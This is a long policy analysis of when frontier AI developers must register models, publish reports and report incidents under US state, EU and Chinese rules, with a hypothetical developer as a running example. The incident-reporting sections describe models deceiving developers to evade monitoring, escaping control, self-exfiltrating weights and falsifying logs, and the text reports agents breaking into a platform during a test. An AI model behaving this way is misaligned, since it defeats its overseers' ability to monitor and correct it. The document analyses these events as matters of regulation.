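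Large frontier developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the framework requirements. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For a company that first qualifies on 1 January 2029, it would start on 1 April. New York's registration rule has no similar grace period for companies that newly qualify.

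Illinois's framework duty may take effect after the Act itself does. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill in July 2026, gives the date as 1 January 2028. If that is right, a developer deploying a model in 2027 would have to summarise its risk assessments before Illinois required it to have a framework for making them. This should matter little for companies that also operate in New York or California, which require a framework sooner.

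### Summaries of internal use

California and New York require large frontier developers to send the state separate summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. One such risk is that a model evades the people and software monitoring it.

The two states differ in who can change the schedule. In California, a developer may set another reasonable schedule by communicating it in writing, according to the statute as reproduced by AGORA. Northmoor could choose to report every six months, and the state would have to argue that six months is unreasonable. In New York, Northmoor would have to request the change and DIGIT would have to agree. Without an agreed alternative, summaries are due 30 days after each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The first summaries, for January to March 2027, would therefore be due by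 30 April.

Both legislatures wrote "any assessment", which on a plain reading doesn't require a developer to make a new assessment each quarter. If Northmoor assesses Curlew in January and not again until October, it has nothing to summarise for the second quarter. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, and in New York and California a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. How often a developer produces useful summaries therefore depends heavily on what it has promised in its framework.

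Both states exempt these filings from public-records requests and restrict which officials may read them. New York may share them with other government bodies.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can require a developer to report a model before it exists. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

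Under Article 52, the provider of such a model (broadly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

Notice can be due weeks earlier because the two weeks can start when a provider knows its model will cross the threshold. Suppose Northmoor plans to sell Curlew in Europe and starts training on 1 March 2027. Its 20,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about six days. If the two weeks ran only from then, notice would be due around 20 March. But companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so according to the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction), providers can know about the threshold before training ends. If Northmoor's board approved the full run on 1 February, notice was arguably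 due by 15 February, two weeks before training began.

It may be hard for the Commission to prove when a company knew its model would cross the compute threshold. A board minute or a chip contract gives a clear date, but an engineer's rough estimate may not. The Commission can still fall back on the date the model crossed the threshold, which the provider can calculate from its own records.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A provider may argue with the notice that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. This list is much closer to model registration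 than New York's list of companies is.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including many below the systemic-risk threshold, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also publish a summary of the material they used for training. Providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

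### The Model Report in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act only briefly describes what the provider of a model with systemic risk must tell regulators when it releases the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way.

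Signatories promise to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a systemic-risk model on the market. The report describes the model's capabilities and expected uses, how the company identified and reduced the risks, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. An American transparency report can be much less detailed, since it needs only summaries.

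The Code lets a company submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company decided to go ahead and how the model changes the overall landscape of systemic risks, but it can leave the supporting detail for the full report.

If Northmoor signs the Code and sends its notification on 15 February 2027, it must confirm a safety framework within four weeks, by 15 March. If it then places Curlew on the EU market on 7 June, the Model Report is due that day. Northmoor could deliver the full report as late as 28 June, not counting public holidays, if it submits an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

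Northmoor must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Under the Code, it must complete the update within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office may therefore learn of a problem more than five business days after Northmoor finds it. If Northmoor causes the problem by changing Curlew, it must finish the update before it puts the changed version on the market.

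For its most capable models, a signatory also sends an updated report at least every six months. Curlew's first update would be due by 7 December. Northmoor could skip it if Curlew hadn't changed since the last report, or if Northmoor was going to release a more capable model within a month.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of new models had the same duties before then, but the Commission couldn't fine them. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Northmoor, 3% would be $24 million. New York's penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which would take almost 66 years to add up to that amount.

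The EU database of high-risk AI systems is separate from these requirements. It covers finished systems with sensitive uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Providers have to register these systems before putting them on the market or into service, though the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. If a recruitment firm built a screening tool on Curlew, the firm would register the tool separately from Northmoor's notice to the Commission about the underlying model.

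### Filing in China

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are the clearest example of a filing due after release. Providers of online services that could shape public opinion or mobilise the public must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting to offer the service. Officials can interpret this category of services broadly enough to include most popular apps.

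The company gives its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The regulator has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. The company must report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. If it doesn't file, officials can warn it and order it to comply, and if it refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

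In practice, companies in China must complete a filing before they open a large generative AI model to the public, although the country's algorithm filing rules look like a precedent for registering a model shortly after release. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, requires services with power over public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. It doesn't say that companies must finish before launch. That requirement comes from a separate filing procedure that regulators have built for generative services.

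For generative services, the Chinese procedure works more like an approval than a notification, although its name, *beian*, means putting something on file. A company can't safely launch until it gets through the procedure. It applies through the provincial internet regulator and submits a security assessment and test results, and officials can test the model themselves. Technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including ones that the model should refuse.

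The regulator reported that 302 generative services had completed the procedure by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Apps that call an already filed model can use a simpler registration with the local regulator. The procedure applies to public services and the models behind them. A company that uses a model only for its own research and offers nothing to the public in China falls outside the Interim Measures.

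If Northmoor offered Curlew as a public chatbot in China, the ten-working-day rule would still apply, but the launch date would usually depend on the approval. The security assessment mainly covers illegal and politically sensitive output, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy, so the Chinese filing could contain little about the catastrophic risks that California and New York ask about.

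### US federal proposals and preemption

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty that started before training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence.

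In September 2024 the department proposed to put this on a quarterly schedule. Companies would have had to file if they were carrying out a large training run or planned one within the next six months. The deadline for the first quarter would have been 15 April. Officials would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. If Northmoor had planned to start training Curlew on 1 August, it would have had to report by 15 April, three and a half months earlier.

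President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Unlike the EU's notice, the proposed reporting would not have depended on when a company "knew" about a future model, because the company would have answered the same question every quarter.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights. Developers could not deploy a system without complying, which makes the requirement closer to a licence than to registration. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Like the copyright bills, this bill will lapse unless it passes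 before the current Congress ends.

The federal government has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, so companies face no fine for breaking it.

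A federal law could also override the state duties, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the head of the Federal Communications Commission to start proceedings on a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the outcome depends on Congress, the courts and the agency's existing powers. New York officials were still preparing for 1 January 2027 when they announced their enforcement unit in November 2026.

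California and New York each allow their regulator to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer can then follow that standard instead. These provisions don't cover transparency reports. Unless Congress overrode the state laws, Northmoor would still have to publish one for Curlew in both states, even if it had sent the same information to a federal agency.

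### How the deadlines compare

The table leaves out the revoked federal order and the bills, since no developer has to file under them.

| Duty | Trigger | Window | Content | Recipient | Maximum or usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer registration, New York and Illinois | Operating as a large frontier developer, from 1 January 2027 | None: file beforehand | In New York, identity, owners and contacts | DIGIT; Illinois' emergency management agency | New York: $1,000 a day; Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
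| Transparency report, California, New York and Illinois | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None: publish beforehand or at the same time | Uses and restrictions; from large developers, risk summaries | The public | California: $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Internal-use summary, California and New York | A regular date | Every three months by default; in New York, 30 days after the quarter | Summary of any risk assessment | Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT | As for transparency reports |
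| Systemic-risk notification, EU | The model meets the condition, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the condition | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Model Report, EU Code | Placing the model on the market | None, or 15 business days with an interim report | Capabilities, risks, safeguards and reasons for release | AI Office | The Code is voluntary; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
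| Algorithm filing, China | Start of the service | Ten working days | Type and use of the algorithm, self-assessment | Internet regulator | 100,000 yuan |
| Generative service filing, China | Public launch | None: file and pass beforehand | Security assessment and test results | Provincial and national internet regulators | Suspension of the service |

Nearly all of these filings that first disclose a model to an authority or the public are due by its release. Longer deadlines mostly apply to changes: 30 days for a revised framework in California and New York, five business days for a revised Model Report in the EU, and ten working days for a changed algorithm in China. Incident reports have their own deadlines, such as 72 hours in New York.

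Two filings can give authorities their first full account of a model after its release. The first is China's algorithm filing, though a generative service in practice needs approval before making it. The second is the delayed Model Report, but the AI Office already has the company's reasons for releasing the model by then. Neither is a precedent for letting a developer release a frontier model and give the authorities nothing for a month. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 get a longer period because they were released before the duties began to apply.

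The internal-use summaries are due on a regular schedule, whether or not a model has been released, changed or caused an accident, so they fit neither group. If Northmoor used Curlew only in its own offices throughout 2027, it would publish no transparency report about the model, but New York could receive four summaries of the model's risks.

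## Should a model be registered before or after release?

New York and Illinois will register AI companies, but neither state will keep a register of models. Researchers have proposed national model registries since 2023, and the two most detailed proposals would both require developers to register a model before the public gets access. There are good arguments for filing later, but most of them support adding a second filing rather than leaving an authority with no information for the first month. The main one is that a developer learns how people use a model only after releasing it.

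### The two registry proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes confidential government registries for generative models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data itself. In the United States, a secure office in an existing department such as Commerce or Energy could run the registry.

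Under the proposal, deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A bank that wanted to use Northmoor's model Curlew would first ask for proof of registration. If Northmoor had filed inadequate or deceptive information, the penalties would include, at a minimum, removal from the registry. The proposal has no deadline in days and doesn't need one, because a developer would have to register a model before it could lawfully deploy it.

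McKernon and colleagues, who included Hadfield, worked out the details a year later. Their proposal relied mainly on the duty on customers for enforcement and added fines for developers, based on annual turnover or charged daily. They didn't set a percentage, but the EU's data protection law, one of their precedents, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which would be $32 million for Northmoor. Anyone could look up whether a model was registered, but only approved officials could read its entry.

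They suggested registering any model that met one of several thresholds, such as training with 10^26 operations or on 10^14 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For a model trained mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the operations threshold would fall to 10^23.

The registry's proponents rejected licensing because they thought AI safety tests were too immature for officials to set a pass mark. Under their proposal, developers would report the tests they had already run, and the registry would not require any particular test.

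### Why file at deployment?

McKernon and colleagues considered every stage at which a developer could file, from preparing the data to final testing. An early filing would give officials more time to study a model, but the developer would have less to tell them. Northmoor can't report Curlew's test results, or the computation it used for fine-tuning, before it has done the work. It would also have to file for experimental models it later abandoned. OpenAI first described GPT-3 as a family of eight models and publicly deployed only some of them.

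American companies register a new drug before clinical trials, a pesticide before manufacturing and a nuclear facility from the design phase onwards. McKernon and colleagues noticed that in each case registration comes before the product can harm the public. For AI models they chose registration just before public deployment, because the developer has accurate information by then and because deployment lets many more people probe the model for weaknesses or find harmful uses that the developer didn't expect.

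They conceded that a model can do harm before deployment, for example if it escapes control during a test or somebody steals its weights. In the long run they wanted governments to have insight into models during development, but this would take much more government infrastructure and more cooperation from developers. They therefore chose deployment partly because of what they thought governments could manage in 2024.

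### When does a new version need a new entry?

Developers change their models often, and a full entry for every change would create too much work for both them and the registry. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families, an idea they took from drug regulation, where pills with the same active ingredient but different doses can share an entry. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's leading version by about 20% in size, training compute, amount of training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name.

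Suppose that Northmoor registers Curlew 1 and then releases two updates.

| Version | Parameters | Training operations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew 1 | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^26 | 30 trillion tokens |
| Curlew 1.1 | 1 trillion | 2.3 × 10^26 | 31 trillion tokens |
| Curlew 1.2 | 1 trillion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 33 trillion tokens |

Curlew 1.1 used 15% more compute than Curlew 1, so Northmoor reports only its name. Curlew 1.2 is harder to classify because it used 25% more compute than Curlew 1, the last version with a full entry, but only about 9% more than Curlew 1.1. McKernon and colleagues compare a new version with the "previously most capable model". Read literally, that means Curlew 1.1, so Northmoor would not have to file a full entry.

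That reading would let a developer increase compute by 19% with each version without ever having to file a full entry, even though four such increases would double the total (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0). The twice-yearly review might catch this, but comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would be simpler.

The 20% test is also hard to apply to capabilities. If Curlew's score on a hacking test rose from 50 to 62, an increase of 24%, Northmoor would have to file a full entry even if the model had not grown. But McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests of this kind don't exist yet, and a developer could choose a test on which its new version improved less.

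Better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute or data, so they also proposed time limits. The limits don't quite match. In one passage, they suggest a full entry for a version released more than about three years after the first registration. In another, a model deployed more than two years after that registration must start a new family. If Northmoor registered Curlew on 7 June 2027, the two-year limit would end on 7 June 2029.

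A developer might put all its models in one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, every model in a family would have to meet the same security requirements and have the same open-weight status. If one version became capable enough that the law required stronger security, the developer would have to apply that security to the whole family, which would give it a reason to register a small, harmless model separately.

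### The case for filing after release

A developer that files after release can describe what it actually released. Plans often change late. OpenAI was still widening access to GPT-6 Astra a week after launch, so an entry written beforehand would soon have been out of date. However, only the information about access is affected. Northmoor knows the size of the version it is releasing, how it was trained and which tests have been run. It can file those facts on release day and correct the rest later.

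Extra time would also let developers do some of the work after a busy launch week. This matters less for large developers in California, New York and Illinois, which must publish a summary of their risk assessments by deployment anyway and could send much of the same material to a registry.

Small developers have a better claim to leniency. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argued in *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* that established companies such as OpenAI can absorb the cost of pre-release compliance far more easily than start-ups can. AEI was criticising government vetting, which would cost much more than filling in a form. A 30-day extension wouldn't reduce the paperwork, so a small developer would gain more from an exemption or a form that takes an hour to complete.

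A more serious worry is that officials could block a model by responding slowly. If Curlew earned half of Northmoor's $800 million in annual revenue, each 30-day wait would delay about $33 million in sales. An authority could have great power over such a company even if it never refused anyone.

In May 2026, a draft US executive order would have sought government access to AI models 90 days before their public launch, while some AI companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. President Trump signed the final version in June, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks developers to give the government access voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini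 pointed out that the order sets no deadlines for officials to respond.

Filing after release removes the risk that the registry will delay a release, because the model is already on sale. A legislature that requires filing by release day can remove most of this risk by treating the duty as complete once the registry receives the form. A computer could issue the registration number in seconds, and officials could read the entry afterwards. The Copyright Office similarly dates a registration from the day it received acceptable papers.

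The best argument for a later filing is that some information doesn't exist on release day. McKernon and colleagues note that real use can reveal behaviour and interactions with other systems that laboratory tests miss. After a month, Northmoor might know how often customers tried to misuse Curlew, how many attempts its safeguards stopped and which unexpected uses had become popular. But Northmoor can still report what it knows in June and add this information in July.

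### The case against waiting

The main danger of registering a model after release is that someone can use it to do harm before the developer files. If developers had 30 days to register, a criminal could use Curlew to attack a hospital before officials knew the model existed.

Defenders of late filing can reply that a form doesn't stop a criminal. If Northmoor hosts Curlew, it can watch for misuse and cut off the attacker, and it may have to file an incident report anyway. An entry protects nobody until an official reads it and warns someone. But even Loesel (2026), who opposed compulsory review before release in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, supported voluntary testing a few weeks beforehand so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response. If officials can use a few weeks' notice, they lose time to prepare when the first notice comes a month after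 launch. The loss is greater with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

A release-day filing can also come too late. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Because the attack happened during a test, a filing triggered by customer release would not have helped officials prevent it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises the concern that similar incidents could go unreported even under European law. Registration on release day gives officials some of the information they lack, but they still need separate reports about incidents and internal use.

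Competition gives companies more reason to delay registration. Suppose Northmoor and a rival both finish their models on 1 June, and each needs two weeks to prepare its risk information for the registry. With a 30-day window after release, the rival can launch immediately and file on 1 July. If Northmoor prepares its information before release, it launches on 15 June and gives up about $15 million of sales. The rule treats both companies equally, but it rewards whichever leaves more work until after launch.

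Under a release-day rule, developers can still rush by submitting an entry with little information. The form therefore needs to require a minimum amount of information, and the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. A fine of $1,000 a day would cost the rival only $14,000 over two weeks, far less than the $15 million at stake.

Waiting until after release also weakens the enforcement method in both registry proposals. A bank can refuse to use an unregistered model if every model on the market has to be registered. If developers have 30 days to file, an unregistered model may be legal on its tenth day, and the bank would have to find out when it was released, and to whom, before deciding whether to use it. Customers would be unable to help enforce the rule in the weeks after release, when officials know least about the model.

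Finally, a deadline that runs from release misses internal use, which the periodic summaries in California and New York cover better. McKernon and colleagues' rule has the same gap, possibly a wider one, because it applies when members of the public get access. Under that rule, Anthropic could have argued that its partner-only release of Claude Mythos Preview did not need to be registered. California's broader definition of deployment would close much of this gap.

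### Objections to any registry

Some critics oppose any registry, whatever its deadline. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that registration can turn into licensing. He says China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement after deployment, but regulators later started withholding approval from models whose safety or politics didn't satisfy them. The history only partly supports his warning, because regulators added a separate procedure for generative AI instead of simply expanding the original requirement.

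Events in the United States support him more directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that section 3(c) of the June order rules out using that section to impose mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the government had other powers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

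Critics with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both called the voluntary programme a de facto licensing regime. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) feared that an approval agency would punish companies the government disliked.

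None of these episodes involved a model registry, and the government didn't need one to act against Anthropic. But the registry proposals contain a power that should worry the same critics. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as a possible "off-switch". Northmoor could launch Curlew without permission, but if officials later suspended the model's registration, its commercial customers would have to stop using it. Software might check the registration every time a customer sent a request. Hadfield has serious risks in mind, such as one developer disclosing a dangerous capability that its competitors haven't tested for.

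A legislature could give a court the power to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from specified causes such as a cyberattack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdowns difficult. Others in the industry would accept more control before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants developers to share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them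 before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would amount to licensing.

Registration could also expose trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposal, citing a breach discovered in 2015 in which hackers stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They would therefore leave out the locations of data centres and other sensitive details about hardware. Hadfield replies that governments already see confidential business information for purposes such as tax. The danger is greatest before launch, when a leaked entry could reveal a product that competitors don't know about. This is a reason to keep any early entry short.

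Other critics doubt that a registry would cover the right models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may quickly go out of date because what a system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that compute thresholds become less useful as developers rely less on pretraining, the long first stage of training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be more dangerous than a larger one if its developer gave it better tools and more time to work on each problem.

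Hadfield replies that she and her co-authors meant the threshold to mark where governments stop understanding the technology, not where danger begins, and that they expected it to move. This is a fair defence of the first threshold, but somebody still has to move it in time. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. That would settle who has to report without measuring each model, but officials who wanted a report on Curlew itself would still have to decide when its entry was due.

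An authority may also collect filings that nobody reads. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, list volume, evasion and coordination between agencies among the main difficulties of registration. The volume depends on the threshold for registration. If ten developers had four model families each and updated each filing twice a year, the registry would receive 80 updates a year, which a small expert staff could read. If the government lowered the threshold to catch capable smaller models and 2,000 families qualified, the registry would receive 4,000. It would be hard to satisfy both critics who think a registry would miss models and critics who think it would be overwhelmed.

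### A short entry at release and a fuller one later

A legislature could combine the two deadlines, requiring a short entry by the day of release and a fuller one after a fixed period. Copyright preregistration works roughly like this, as does the interim report that the EU's Code of Practice allows. The table shows one way to divide the information between the two entries.

| Subject | Short entry, by release | Fuller entry, later |
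|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, emergency contact, version, release date | Corrections |
| Access | Hosted or open-weight, and who can use it | Number and kinds of users, changes in access |
| Training | Total compute and whether it passes the threshold | Breakdown of compute, sources of data |
| Dangerous capabilities | Main test results and known serious weaknesses | Methods, detailed results, tests finished after release |
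| Use | Intended uses and safeguards | Misuse found, unexpected uses, how well the safeguards worked |

This keeps most of the advantages of filing later. Northmoor would have time to write up its tests properly and could include data on real use. From the first day, officials would know that Curlew existed, what its developer feared and whom to call, and customers could check its registration number.

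A developer could abuse the system by putting all the bad news in the second filing. Suppose Northmoor's tests show in May that Curlew can plan a cyberattack without help, and Northmoor releases Curlew in June. If the law lets the company leave that result out until July, the short entry is close to useless. The law should require the short entry to include any result that might lead officials to warn somebody or ask an urgent question, even if the developer hasn't finished analysing it. For an open-weight model, very little about risk should wait for the second filing.

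Two filings are also more work than one, and the gain over McKernon and colleagues' design is modest. Their design would already require a full entry before deployment and a review twice a year, so the registry might get data on real use within six months. The combined design would collect that data sooner and make the first form easier to complete. A legislature could spare small developers the extra work by requiring the second filing only from large ones.

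If Northmoor missed the second deadline, a daily fine large enough to matter to the company, with a public note that the entry was overdue, would put pressure on it without cutting off its customers. If registration lapsed automatically instead, every customer would have to stop using Curlew because of late paperwork, and officials could shut a model down by disputing whether its entry was complete.

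## How soon must AI incidents be reported?

After a serious accident, a frontier developer has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York or Illinois. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it has between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The three states also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident puts people in immediate danger. These deadlines apply only to events that meet a legal definition, and most of the events in the states' definition count only if they have harmed someone. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt as a result, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states.

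### Critical safety incidents in the three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
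- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* list the same four events. In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

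This definition has some odd results. If Northmoor lost control of its model Curlew and a robot that Curlew was operating broke one worker's wrist, Northmoor would have to file a report. If Curlew wrecked $200 million of equipment but hurt nobody, Northmoor probably would not have to, unless Curlew had also deceived the company. It is also unclear how much harm must occur for a catastrophic risk to "materialise". Suppose terrorists used Curlew's advice to build a weapon that killed 20 people. Northmoor could argue that the law is about risks to more than 50 people, and the state could reply that the weapon could have killed that many.

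Legislators narrowed the definition to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists a change that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law's chapter on whistleblowers keeps part of a wider definition, in which stolen model weights count if they lead to property damage. That chapter protects employees who handle such risks, but doesn't widen what the company must report.

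New York initially went further in the same direction. The first version of its RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covered several kinds of near miss if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised access to them, and a model acting without a user's request. Three months after signing the act, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the whole article with one much closer to California's.

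The deception event is therefore the only near miss left in the three laws. It matters because a model that falsifies its logs may be the best early warning a developer gets. But this part of the definition applies only if Curlew deceives Northmoor itself, not just a customer.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

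- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

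The Code's cybersecurity category includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. The Act's definition mentions neither. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't require it to report a breach that harms nobody, but a company that has signed the Code has promised to report such breaches.

The table compares how the two definitions treat some invented events.

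| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Thieves use the stolen weights in a cyberattack that injures a patient | Report | Report within 5 days |
| A model escapes control and causes $200 million of damage but no injuries | No report | Report within 15 days, or sooner if it disrupts infrastructure or breaches security |
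| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no harm yet | Report, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | No report for the deception alone |
| A model illegally screens out job applicants by ethnicity | No report | Report within 15 days |

Each side of the table is stricter in some ways. European officials would hear about more kinds of harm and about stolen weights, while American officials would have a better claim to be told about a deceptive model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

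Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that controls a water supply or screens job applicants. The company that provides the system, which is often not the developer of the underlying model, reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It has two days to report disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other reportable incident. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, so this duty will apply to few systems before 2 December 2027.

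The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, with a template for the report. Under the guidance's broad interpretation of "indirectly", harm can count if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on the result gives the wrong treatment, even though a person made the final decision.

### When does the time start?

California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. The law doesn't define that word, so it's unclear whether the 15 days start when the developer learns of an event or when it realizes that the event meets the legal definition, which could be two weeks later. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident in its opening summary but 15 days from discovery in its detailed description. If an intruder had been inside Northmoor's network for six months before being discovered, those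 two deadlines would be very different.

According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has. The legislature presumably meant whichever comes first, because otherwise the second phrase would have little effect. But a company could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, and so wait for its own formal determination. Fisher Phillips' summary for clients, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, mentions only the determination.

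Illinois has removed this problem by starting the reporting period at reasonable belief alone. A "determination" trigger in effect lets the company choose when the period starts, but under the Illinois rule Northmoor can't gain time by postponing the meeting where its managers decide how to classify the event. An official can also check the date afterwards by asking who read which logs and when.

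Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to developers, because Northmoor could read about an explosion in the newspaper without knowing that Curlew had a part in it. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, its customer becoming aware of the incident. A customer that is slow to tell the provider could therefore use up some of the provider's time.

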